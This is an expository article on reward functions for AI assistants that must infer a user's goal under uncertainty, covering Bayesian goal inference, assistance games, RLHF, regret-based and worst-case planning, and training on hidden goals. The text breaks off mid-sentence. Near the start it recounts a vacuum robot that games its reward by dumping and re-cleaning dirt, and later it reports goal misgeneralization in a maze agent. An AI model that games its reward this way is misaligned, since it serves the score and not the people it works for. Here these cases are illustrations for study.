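# Reward functions for assistants that infer human intent under uncertainty

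## What does it mean to reward an assistant for serving a goal it does not know?

An AI assistant acts on a person's behalf, and people seldom tell it everything they want. Developers commonly train such systems with a reward function, a rule that assigns a numerical score to the system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An assistant's reward should measure how well it serves the person's goal, but the assistant can observe only the person's words and actions, which usually fit several goals. Since the 2000s, one line of research has given the assistant a probability for each goal the person might have and scored its actions against all of those goals together.

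Suppose a person tells a desktop assistant to "clear out the old project folder". They may need the disk space and have no further use for the files (*space*), want the folder out of sight but safe in an archive (*archive*), or want the drafts and duplicates gone and the final documents left where they are (*tidy*).

An assistant that takes the words literally deletes everything, which is fine for someone who wants the space but a permanent loss for someone who wanted the archive. Exact instructions fail in other settings too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it again. Obedience limits a robot even when its orders are sensible. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*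 (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) showed, for a simple model of a robot under orders, that the robot can outperform the person only by deviating from what the person tells it.

The assistant cannot solve this problem by acting on the most likely goal. If that goal is *archive*, at 40 per cent, it will be wrong more often than right. Such an assistant also ignores how serious each mistake would be. An unwanted archive takes a minute to remove, while deleted files may be gone for good. But an assistant that waits until one goal is nearly certain misses most of the chance to help. Javdani, Srinivasa and colleagues (2017), who study robots that share control with a human operator, observed that a system may be unable to predict the operator's goal with confidence until the operator has almost reached it, though it could have helped much earlier by moving towards several goals at once. Similarly, the assistant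 can list exact duplicates in the folder, which helps if the goal is *space* or *tidy* and does no harm if it is *archive*.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) write in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that an assistant that does not know its user's goal can ask, work towards the most likely goals, or do something that helps with many of them. They thought direct questions were often difficult because people and computers lacked a common language. Language models have removed most of that obstacle, so the choice between asking and acting matters more now.

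### Terms and notation

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the folder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The facts about the situation that bear on what happens next | Which files exist, and where |
| Action | $a$ | One thing the person or the assistant can do | Delete a file, move it, ask a question, do nothing |
| Goal | $g$ | What the person wants from the interaction | *Space*, *archive* or *tidy* |
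| Reward | $R(s,a;g)$ | The immediate worth of an action, given the goal | Deleting a draft earns +1 under *tidy* and −1 under *archive* |
| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | A rule giving the probability of each action in each state | Delete duplicates while any remain, then stop |
| Value | $Q_g(s,a)$ | Expected total reward from taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible for $g$ afterwards | Creating an empty archive earns nothing at once but has a high value under *archive* |
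| Belief | $b(g)$ | The assistant's probability for each goal, given what it has seen so far | 0.4 *archive*, 0.3 *space*, 0.3 *tidy* |

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. An assistant that knew the goal $g$ would face such a process, and any policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q_g$ would be optimal. If the assistant does not know the goal, it has to learn about it from the person.

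### Learning the goal from what a person does

Learning from behaviour takes a user model, which is an assumption $\pi_H(a \mid s,g)$ about how likely a person with goal $g$ is to take action $a$ in state $s$. When the assistant sees the person do $a$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one $b'$:

$$b'(g) = \frac{b(g)\,\pi_H(a \mid s,g)}{\sum_{g'} b(g')\,\pi_H(a \mid s,g')}$$

A goal becomes more probable if the person's action was more likely under that goal than under the others. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) used this update in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and pointed out that its accuracy depends on how well the assumed policy matches the person's real one.

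The usual user model assumes that people mostly do what serves their goal, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s,g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)$$

This is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces it to work by Luce in 1959. $Q_g$ is the value of the person's own action, which Fern and colleagues compute as if no assistant were present. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit they approach optimality. Fern and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that many tasks worth assisting are easy but laborious, so people perform them close to optimally.

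Suppose that before the assistant does anything, the person deletes one old draft by hand. Leaving the draft alone has a value of 0 under every goal. Deleting it has a value of 1 under *tidy*, −1 under *archive*, and 0 under *space*, where one small file makes no difference. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the deletion a probability of 0.73 under *tidy*, 0.50 under *space* and 0.27 under *archive*. The new belief in each goal is the starting belief multiplied by this probability, rescaled so that the new beliefs sum to one. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$.

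| Goal | Belief before | After, $\beta = 0$ | After, $\beta = 1$ | After, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Archive* | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| *Space* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| *Tidy* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

$\beta$ sets how much the assistant infers from a single action. When $\beta$ is 0, the assistant learns nothing, and when it is 3, one deletion nearly rules out *archive*. In the limit of perfect rationality, the probability of *archive* falls to exactly zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

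The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward function, which means a case where the researcher already knows what the options are worth. The formula also treats every error as a random slip. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that such noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents* adds that the formula leaves out the effort of working out which option is best.

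### Assistance games and assistance POMDPs

The person need not be a passive source of evidence. Someone who knows that the assistant is watching can choose actions that make the goal plain. An assistance game is a two-player model that allows for this: person and assistant share one reward function, and only the person knows the goal on which it depends. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal, from a distribution known to both players. The person sees the goal. At each step both players choose an action, both observe what the other did, the state changes, and each receives the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;g)$. The best pair of policies maximises

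$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; g)\right]$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

An assistant can earn reward for serving a goal it does not know, because the goal is used to compute the reward but the assistant's policy takes only past states and actions as input. During training, a simulator can sample the goal and compute the reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Minecraft house-building game in which only the simulated person sees the plan of the house. In real use, nobody supplies the reward, and the assistant has to act on its belief about the goal.

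A small example from the 2016 paper shows why the person counts as a player. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The goal $g$ is a number between 0 and 1, so that each paperclip is worth $g$ and each staple $1-g$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let $g$ be 0.49. If only the first step counted, the person should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that started with all values of $g$ equally likely, and that assumes the person is acting for immediate reward, would learn from two staples only that $g$ is below one half. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, and the robot reads this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 at the first step, the person gains 4.1 at the second. Hadfield-Menell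 and colleagues proved more generally that behaviour that is optimal in isolation can be suboptimal in the shared game.

If a designer fixes the person's policy in advance, the person becomes part of the environment and the assistant faces a simpler, single-agent problem called the assistance POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The full state is the pair $(s,g)$, but the assistant sees only $s$. The goal $g$ stays hidden and constant for the whole interaction. In Fern and colleagues' construction, whenever the assistant does nothing, the model draws the person's next action from $\pi_H(a \mid s,g)$ and shows it to the assistant, which updates its belief about $g$ by Bayes' rule. The assistant needs to remember only the current state and this belief. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the best response to a fixed human policy in an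 assistance game is the solution of such a POMDP. But a fixed policy cannot adapt to the way the assistant learns, so the model leaves out the person's incentive to teach.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on examples of good responses to instructions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this fine-tuning teaches the model how to respond but not which responses are better. The model therefore writes several answers to the same prompt, and human annotators mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to assign scores $r$ that reproduce those choices. They usually assume that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability $e^{r(y_1)}/(e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)})$,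 which is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the canonical choice. The reward model gives each answer one score, and the standard procedure includes no belief about what a particular user wants.

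### How the field developed

Calendar schedulers, email filters and printer diagnosis tools each used their own techniques, and Fern and colleagues proposed their 2007 model as a common framework for such assistants. They tested it with 12 people playing small computer games. In one game, the players crossed a grid of rooms to fetch an object, and the assistant, which did not know which object, tried to open the right doors ahead of them. According to the 2014 journal version, the assistant cut the players' actions by more than half. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78 per cent. For the journal version, they also tested the model on real folders, using a record of 810 requests to open or save files and a simulated user. It needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request, compared with 1.37 for a predictor built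 specially for the job. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli analysed the general problem under the name hidden-goal Markov decision process, in what they believed to be the first formal study of its computational difficulty.

Robotics researchers came to the problem from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is at least close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with using this method to build assistants. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act efficiently rather than instructively, so it doesn't account for them explaining a step or answering a question. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, fixed both problems. "Assistance game" has since become the broader term, and in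 a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the simplest base case of an assistance game.

RLHF, which grew largely out of work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, spread much further than assistance games and was the default way to train assistants by 2022. It kept human judgement but dropped the person who acts alongside the assistant and any explicit uncertainty about what that person wants. Assistance games were used less mainly because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. The solvers of the 2010s explicitly tracked the assistant's belief about the person's goal, and they scaled very badly as the amount of hidden information grew. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool, and that the Bayesian inference then available could not track uncertainty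 about objectives in truly advanced systems. Laidlaw and colleagues add that an assistance game, unlike RLHF, needs a model of how people respond to the assistant's actions. Arguably, the theory had also produced little that people training language models could use.

Work picked up again in 2025, when Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier studies had handled around ten. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studied the full two-player game, in which the person can infer the assistant's belief and take it into account when acting. In human–computer interaction, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026)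 proposed a decision-theoretic model that splits an interface into a passive task, which changes predictably when the user acts, and an active assistant, which keeps rearranging the task for the user's benefit.

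## How are possible goals and the best behaviour for each combined into one reward?

An assistant can have a well-founded belief about the person's goal and know the best behaviour for every goal, yet still not know what to do, because different goals call for different actions. The reward has to set how much an action gains by serving one goal and loses by hindering another. Designers have four main options. They can use the action's probability-weighted average value across the possible goals, reward the probability that the action is a right one, or penalise the assistant for achieving less than it would have if it had known the goal. They can also draw a goal at random in each training episode and reward the assistant according to that goal without revealing it.

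A new version of the folder example shows where these designs differ. The person asks the assistant to "deal with the old project folder". They may want to free disk space, tidy the folder for their own use, or hand the project over to a colleague. The assistant can delete the folder, sort its files, package them with a guide for the colleague, or compress everything into an archive. The archive frees most of the space, removes the clutter and keeps the files, so it is fairly good for every goal but best for none. The payoffs are illustrative, and each action ends the task. The best payoff for each goal is 10, and regret is how far an action's payoff falls below that.

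| Action | Free space (0.5) | Tidy up (0.3) | Hand over (0.2) | Expected value | Probability of being best | Expected regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −20 | −20 | −5 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Sort | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Package | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 10 |
| Archive | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

An assistant archives the folder whether it maximises expected value or minimises its largest regret. An assistant that maximises its chance of picking the best action deletes it instead, even though deletion has the lowest expected value of the four actions.

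### Expected value and hindsight optimisation

The expected-value reward weights an action's value under each goal by the probability of that goal, given the history $h$ of everything the assistant has seen:

$$R_{\text{EV}}(s,a) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\, Q_g(s,a)$$

For the archive, this is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.3. The formula is standard decision theory for a one-off decision, but in a longer interaction its meaning depends on what $Q_g$ assumes about later steps.

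Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied it to a robot arm that a person steers towards one of several objects. Their $Q_g$ is the cost of making a movement now and acting optimally for $g$ from then on. Only a robot that knew the goal could do that, so the formula assumes that the robot will know the goal after the next step. Researchers call this shortcut QMDP or hindsight optimisation. It overestimates what the assistant can achieve, because it allows a different next action for each goal, when the assistant will have to choose one action for all the goals that are still possible:

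$$\max_{a'} \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(s',a') \;\le\; \sum_g b(g) \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a')$$

In the folder example, the left side is 6.3 and the right side is 10. Now suppose the assistant can also wait, with a penalty of 1, or ask the person what they want, with a penalty of 2. The shortcut assumes that the goal is known after either action and that the assistant then earns 10. Waiting therefore scores 9, asking scores 8 and archiving scores 6.3, so the assistant waits. If the person does nothing more, the belief stays the same and the assistant waits again, although asking and getting a clear answer would have been worth 8. The formula gives no credit for gathering information because it assumes that the information will arrive anyway. Fern and colleagues, who used the same formula in their assistants, observed that the assistant often does nothing when its belief is widely spread.

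Javdani and colleagues had reasons to accept this. A person steering a robot continually supplies new evidence, so the robot can learn the goal without acting to gather information. The calculation is fast enough for continuous movement, and a robot that kept consulting its user would probably annoy them. Javdani and colleagues also computed $Q_g$ as though the person would let go and the robot would finish alone, so errors in the user model could distort the robot's belief about the goal but not the values.

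They compared this robot with one that predicted the most likely goal and blended its own movement with the user's according to its confidence. With hindsight optimisation, users completed grasping tasks faster and with less input. Yet users tended to prefer the blending robot, because it left them more in control. An average over goals includes only what the designer has put into $Q_g$, so if users care about being overridden, $Q_g$ has to include a penalty for it.

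How much the shortcut loses depends on the task. Fern and colleagues tested a partial remedy in simulations of their door-opening game by letting the assistant search a few steps ahead, so that it could account for how its actions would change its later beliefs. Searching three steps ahead raised the saving in user actions from 54 to 62 per cent, but it also raised the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In that game, the person's movements revealed most of what the assistant needed.

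*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which the one-step assumption is exactly right. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each place one more. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side and puts the first one there. A robot that models the person as working alone expects someone building the other shape to start at the side half the time too. Its belief in the correct shape rises only from $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it assumes the person to be. If $b$ was below one third, the new belief is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. If "side" instead signals one shape and "top" signals the other, the person can reveal the goal in a single move without losing any reward, and the robot can act on it at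 once. When the person has no way to signal the goal without losing reward, the one-step assumption is usually optimistic.

The same formula works for verbal instructions. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) receives an ambiguous instruction and samples goals and plans the person might have. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the samples, again as if it would soon learn which sample was right.

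### The need for a common scale

Averaging across goals makes sense only if a point under one goal is worth as much as a point under another. Multiplying every payoff in the hand-over column by ten keeps the order of the actions within that goal, but raises the expected value of packaging from 2 to 20 and that of archiving from 6.3 to 15.3. The assistant then switches to packaging the folder for a colleague who probably has no use for it. Minimising the largest regret, which is now 10 for packaging and 50 for archiving, leads to the same switch. Adding a constant to every payoff in a column doesn't change the choice, because it raises the expected value of every action equally.

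The tenfold increase could be an error in units, or a failed handover could matter ten times as much to this person. It is hard to tell which from their behaviour, because a smaller $\beta$ can offset larger payoffs. An assistant can learn the relative scale of two goals from behaviour only if it assumes that the person is equally careful in pursuing both.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, met the same problem with ethical theories in place of goals. They considered an agent that gives each theory a probability and maximises the weighted sum of the theories' rewards. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. Preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice do not prevent this, because they determine a utility function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.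 Ecoffet and Lehman therefore normalised the values. In the notation for goals, their method replaces $Q_g(s,a)$ with

$$\frac{Q_g(s,a) - \mu_g(s)}{\sigma_g}$$

where $\mu_g(s)$ is the mean value over all the actions in state $s$ and $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance over actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. In the folder example the archive then scores 0.58 and every other action scores below zero, whether or not somebody has multiplied the hand-over payoffs by ten.

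Normalising removes real differences in importance along with accidental ones, so if the handover does matter ten times as much, the assistant can no longer take that into account. It also makes the result depend on which actions are listed. Suppose the beliefs are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the designer rescales each goal's payoffs so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1. With sort, package and archive on the list, sort beats archive by 0.76 to 0.67. Deletion is so bad for tidying that adding delete widens that goal's range of payoffs, which shrinks the rescaled gap between sort and archive. Archive then beats sort by 0.83 to 0.81, although delete itself scores only 0.2. Without rescaling, sort wins in both cases. Ecoffet and Lehman link this kind of reversal to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting system can be immune to irrelevant options, respect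 unanimous preferences and have no dictator.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem in the assistants they have built by using a natural unit. Fern and colleagues counted the user's actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues counted correctly placed blocks. A desktop assistant has no such unit for comparing lost files with a cluttered screen, so someone has to supply the numbers. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, noted that people find it extremely hard to say precisely how strongly they prefer one thing to another. With their method, a person only has to say whether an action is worth at least some amount, and can do so by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or a worse one. Comparing goals this way is harder than comparing outcomes, because a person with one goal has to imagine having another.

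### Action matching

The action-matching reward avoids the need for a common scale. It requires only a set $\Pi(s,g)$ of acceptable actions for each goal, and it equals the probability that the assistant's action belongs to the set for the person's true goal:

$$R_{\text{match}}(s,a) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\, \mathbf{1}[a \in \Pi(s,g)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula is an expected value in which every acceptable action is worth 1 and every unacceptable action is worth 0, so it assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. In the folder example, deletion would still have the highest score, 0.5, even if the payoff for wrongly deleting the files were −20,000. Developers may adopt this reward, action matching, without intending to if they train an assistant to predict what an expert who knew the goal would do and score it by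 how often it is right.

Matching also rules out compromises if only the best action counts as acceptable. The archive scores zero because it comes second under each of the goals free space, tidy up and hand over. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar flaw, which they called "No Compromise", in a scheme where each ethical theory has a budget of votes to distribute among actions. An action could not win unless it was the best one under at least one theory.

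A designer can relax this by accepting any action whose payoff is close to the best. With a tolerance of 5 points, archiving is acceptable under all three goals and scores 1. With a tolerance of 3, it ties with deletion at 0.5, and below 3 it loses. But a tolerance makes the reward depend on the size of the payoffs again, so it matters whether 5 points means the same thing under every goal.

### When wrong help costs nothing

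Suppose the assistant shows the person a button for the action it expects them to want, instead of deleting or archiving anything itself. If the suggestion is wrong, the person ignores it. All mistakes are then equally harmless, so action matching is the right reward.

Fern and Tadepalli formalised this case as the helper-action problem. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant offers to help with one action. If that action is acceptable for the person's goal, the person takes it and the assistant earns 1. Otherwise the person does something else that suits the goal, and the assistant earns 0. In the door-opening game, for instance, a player whose assistant opens the wrong door is no worse off than a player with no assistant. An assistant that knew the goal would never have an offer rejected, so regret is the number of rejected offers.

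The assistant can follow a simple rule. It keeps a set $C$ of goals that are consistent with everything the person has done, and it offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of $C$, measured by the goals' starting probabilities $P(g)$. On average, the number of rejected offers is then no more than the entropy of the starting distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H(P) = \sum_g P(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(g)}$$

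The proof shows that each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. Let $P(C)$ be the total starting probability of the goals in $C$, and let $G(a)$ be the set of goals for which $a$ is acceptable.

1. The assistant offers $a$, and the person rejects it and does $a^*$ instead. The true goal is therefore in $G(a^*)$ and not in $G(a)$. Let $C'$ be the set of goals that are still possible.
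2. The rule chose $a$ over $a^*$, so $P(C \cap G(a)) \ge P(C \cap G(a^*))$. Every goal in $C'$ is also in $C \cap G(a^*)$, so $P(C \cap G(a)) \ge P(C')$.
3. $C'$ and $C \cap G(a)$ have no goals in common, and both lie inside $C$. Hence $P(C') + P(C \cap G(a)) \le P(C)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $2P(C') \le P(C)$, so the rejection has at least halved the remaining probability. An accepted offer can only shrink it further or leave it unchanged.
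5. The probability starts at 1, so after $n$ rejections it is at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always still in the set, which means that $P(g) \le 2^{-n}$, or $n \le \log_2 (1/P(g))$.
6. Averaging this limit over the goals, each weighted by its probability $P(g)$, gives $H(P)$.

For the folder goals, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49, so the person will reject fewer than 1.5 offers on average, however long the task goes on. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3, and the person will reject at most three offers in any single task.

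No assistant can do much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli described a task shaped like a binary tree, with a goal at the end of each branch. At every fork the two directions are equally likely, so any assistant is wrong half the time. A tree with eight goals has three forks on the way to each goal, so any assistant averages at least 1.5 rejections. With $|G|$ goals the minimum average is $\log_2|G|/2$, half the upper bound. Fern and Tadepalli left open where the best achievable guarantee lies between the two.

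The guarantee also survives a wrong starting distribution. If the assistant uses $\tilde P$ when the true probabilities are $P$, the limit in step 5 becomes $\log_2(1/\tilde P(g))$, and its average over the true distribution is

$$\sum_g P(g)\log_2\frac{1}{\tilde P(g)} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \tilde P)$$

The extra term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\tilde P$ is from $P$ and is zero when they are equal. Suppose all eight goals are equally likely, but the assistant gives one of them a probability of one half and divides the rest equally among the other seven. The bound rises from 3 to about 3.46. If the assistant gives a possible goal zero probability, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. If nothing is known about the goals, the assistant can treat them as equally likely, which limits the rejections in any task to $\log_2|G|$. For a thousand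 folders, that means at most nine rejected suggestions.

If the person has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal, the rule is exactly optimal. The person will take that action whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant learns the same amount from every offer and loses nothing by going for the immediate reward.

These results assume that people are competent without help, accept an offer whenever it suits them, and lose nothing by ignoring a bad one. Fern and Tadepalli thought this was true of many products, from autocomplete to Microsoft's Paperclip, but the Paperclip's reputation suggests that unwanted offers do some harm. If each rejected offer carries a penalty of $c$, an offer is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above $c/(1+c)$. Matching still identifies the best offer, but the assistant also needs a rule for when to stay silent. If some wrong actions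 do much more harm than others, as deletion does, matching no longer identifies the best action.

### Regret and worst-case planning

Instead of adding up what an action achieves, a designer can subtract what it fails to achieve. The expected regret of an action is

$$\sum_g P(g \mid h)\Big[\max_{a'} Q_g(s,a') - Q_g(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets does not depend on the action $a$, so for a fixed belief, expected regret is a constant minus the expected value (10 minus the expected value in the folder example). Minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising expected value. The smallest expected regret in the table, 3.7, is the expected value lost by having to choose without knowing the goal.

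Worst-case regret, also called minimax regret, ignores the probabilities and looks for the action whose largest regret over all possible goals is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_g \Big[\max_{a'} Q_g(s,a') - Q_g(s,a)\Big]$$

A worst-case assistant can choose differently from an expected-value assistant. If the probability that the user wants to free space rises to 0.9 and the other two goals have a probability of 0.05 each, deletion has an expected value of 7 and archiving 6.85, so an expected-value assistant deletes. A worst-case assistant still archives, because deletion can cause a regret of 30. It might do even better by choosing at random. If it archives with probability 10/11 and packages with probability 1/11, its largest expected regret falls from 5 to about 4.5.

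Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret for problems in which the designer knows only a range of possible reward functions. Their algorithm starts with a candidate policy and searches for the reward function and rival policy that give the candidate the largest regret. It adds this pair to the list of cases a candidate must handle, computes a new candidate, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. If the final policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function is true. In the folder example, nothing can beat archiving by more than 5.

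They preferred minimax regret to maximin, an older rule that picks the action with the best worst-case payoff and tends to be very conservative. Suppose the person might instead be looking for a file that was lost years ago, a goal under which every action scores −25. All four actions then have the same worst case, so a maximin assistant has no reason to prefer any of them. But every action has zero regret under this goal, so it doesn't affect the choice of a minimax-regret assistant, which still archives the folder.

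Worst-case regret also matters in training, where rare goals are easy to neglect. If handovers make up one per cent of the training requests, an assistant that never packages anything loses very little on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect with an agent that searched mazes for cheese. The cheese was usually in one corner, so an agent that ran to the corner scored nearly as well as one that looked for the cheese. The paper proved that if the mazes that separate these two goals are rare enough, approximately maximising expected value can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. Regret-based training uses an adversary that picks the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short, so it would train a corner-seeking agent on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods were more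 reliable in experiments, though they sometimes failed too. The agent could see the maze, but an assistant cannot see the goal, so it will have some regret even after perfect training.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used worst-case planning to deal with mistakes in the reward function itself. They treated the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the one the designer has in mind. In their model, a designer with true reward weights $w^*$ is more likely to write down weights $\tilde w$ if those lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

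$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{true reward of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in training}]\big)$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about $w^*$. Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot stays uncertain about how much lava matters, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

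Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that maximising the expected reward makes no use of this uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average of the possible rewards. Their robot instead drew a sample of reward functions from its belief and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In simulated worlds where lava appeared only after training, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. The drawback is that such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable such as a pot of gold.

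This kind of caution needs a reference point. Subtracting 30 from every payoff in the hand-over column leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so archiving is still the best choice by both expected value and regret. But the worst payoff for archiving is now −25 and the worst for packaging is −20, so a robot that plans for the worst payoff would package. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the zero point in three ways: at the value of the starting state, at the value of typical behaviour in training, and at a level based on all the paths available. The first makes an uncertain robot stay where it is. The second worked best in their tests, although they expected the right choice to vary from case to case. Regret in effect uses another reference point, the best that anyone could have done for the goal in question.

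### Training on hidden goals

Each design so far requires someone to compute the belief. The remaining option leaves that to training. At the start of each episode, a simulator draws a goal $g$ from a distribution $P(g)$, shows it only to a simulated person, and pays the assistant according to it. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim P(g)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;g)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

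In any one episode, the assistant is paid for a single goal. But its action can depend only on the history $h_t$, and many episodes with different goals share the same history. The average reward for taking $a$ after $h_t$, across all those episodes, is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s_t,a;g) \mid h_t] = \sum_g P(g \mid h_t)\, R(s_t,a;g)$$

This is the immediate reward averaged over the correct Bayesian belief, although nobody has calculated that belief. If the folder request is the whole interaction, archiving earns 7, 6 or 5 depending on the episode and 6.3 on average, so archiving is the best policy. In longer interactions, this design also corrects the flaw in hindsight optimisation. The assistant's later actions can use only what it has learned, so an action that reveals the goal leads to higher rewards later, and training credits that action for those rewards.

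Research on meta-learning, which trains one system on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones, relies on the same argument. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a system with memory, trained this way, comes close to the best possible strategy because it learns to store in memory what a Bayesian calculation would need. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a system that minimises its loss behaves indistinguishably from one that infers the hidden variable explicitly. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent learns by trial which of several options gives the most reward. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough for one kind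 of agent to approximately simulate the other.

These are small tasks, and training can fall well short of the ideal on larger ones. Laidlaw and colleagues used hidden goals in their Minecraft game, where the assistant and the simulated person shared a reward of +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. They first trained the assistant with PPO, an algorithm common in RLHF. It built essentially none of the house, and the best of several modified versions built about 7 per cent. They attributed this to noise in the reward. An action that is sensible given the belief will still be wrong for some of the sampled goals, and the reward also varies with what the simulated person does. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing or breaking a block usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do very little. Using the average reward over the belief would remove some of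 this noise without changing the best policy, but it would require computing the belief, which sampling goals avoids.

When goals are hidden, the goal distribution and user model are as much a part of the specification as the reward function. The assistant learns to act on beliefs that are correct for the simulator but may be wrong for its real users. If freeing space is the goal in 90 per cent of training episodes, and tidying and handing over are the goals in 5 per cent each, the assistant will learn to delete the folder, even if the payoffs are exactly those in the table. Similarly, if the simulated users always say "archive" when they want to keep their files, the assistant will learn that anyone who doesn't say it is happy to lose them.

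## What does uncertainty about the goal encourage an assistant to do?

Uncertainty about the goal changes how an assistant behaves mainly when the assistant expects to learn more. Suppose its belief $b$ will never change again. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

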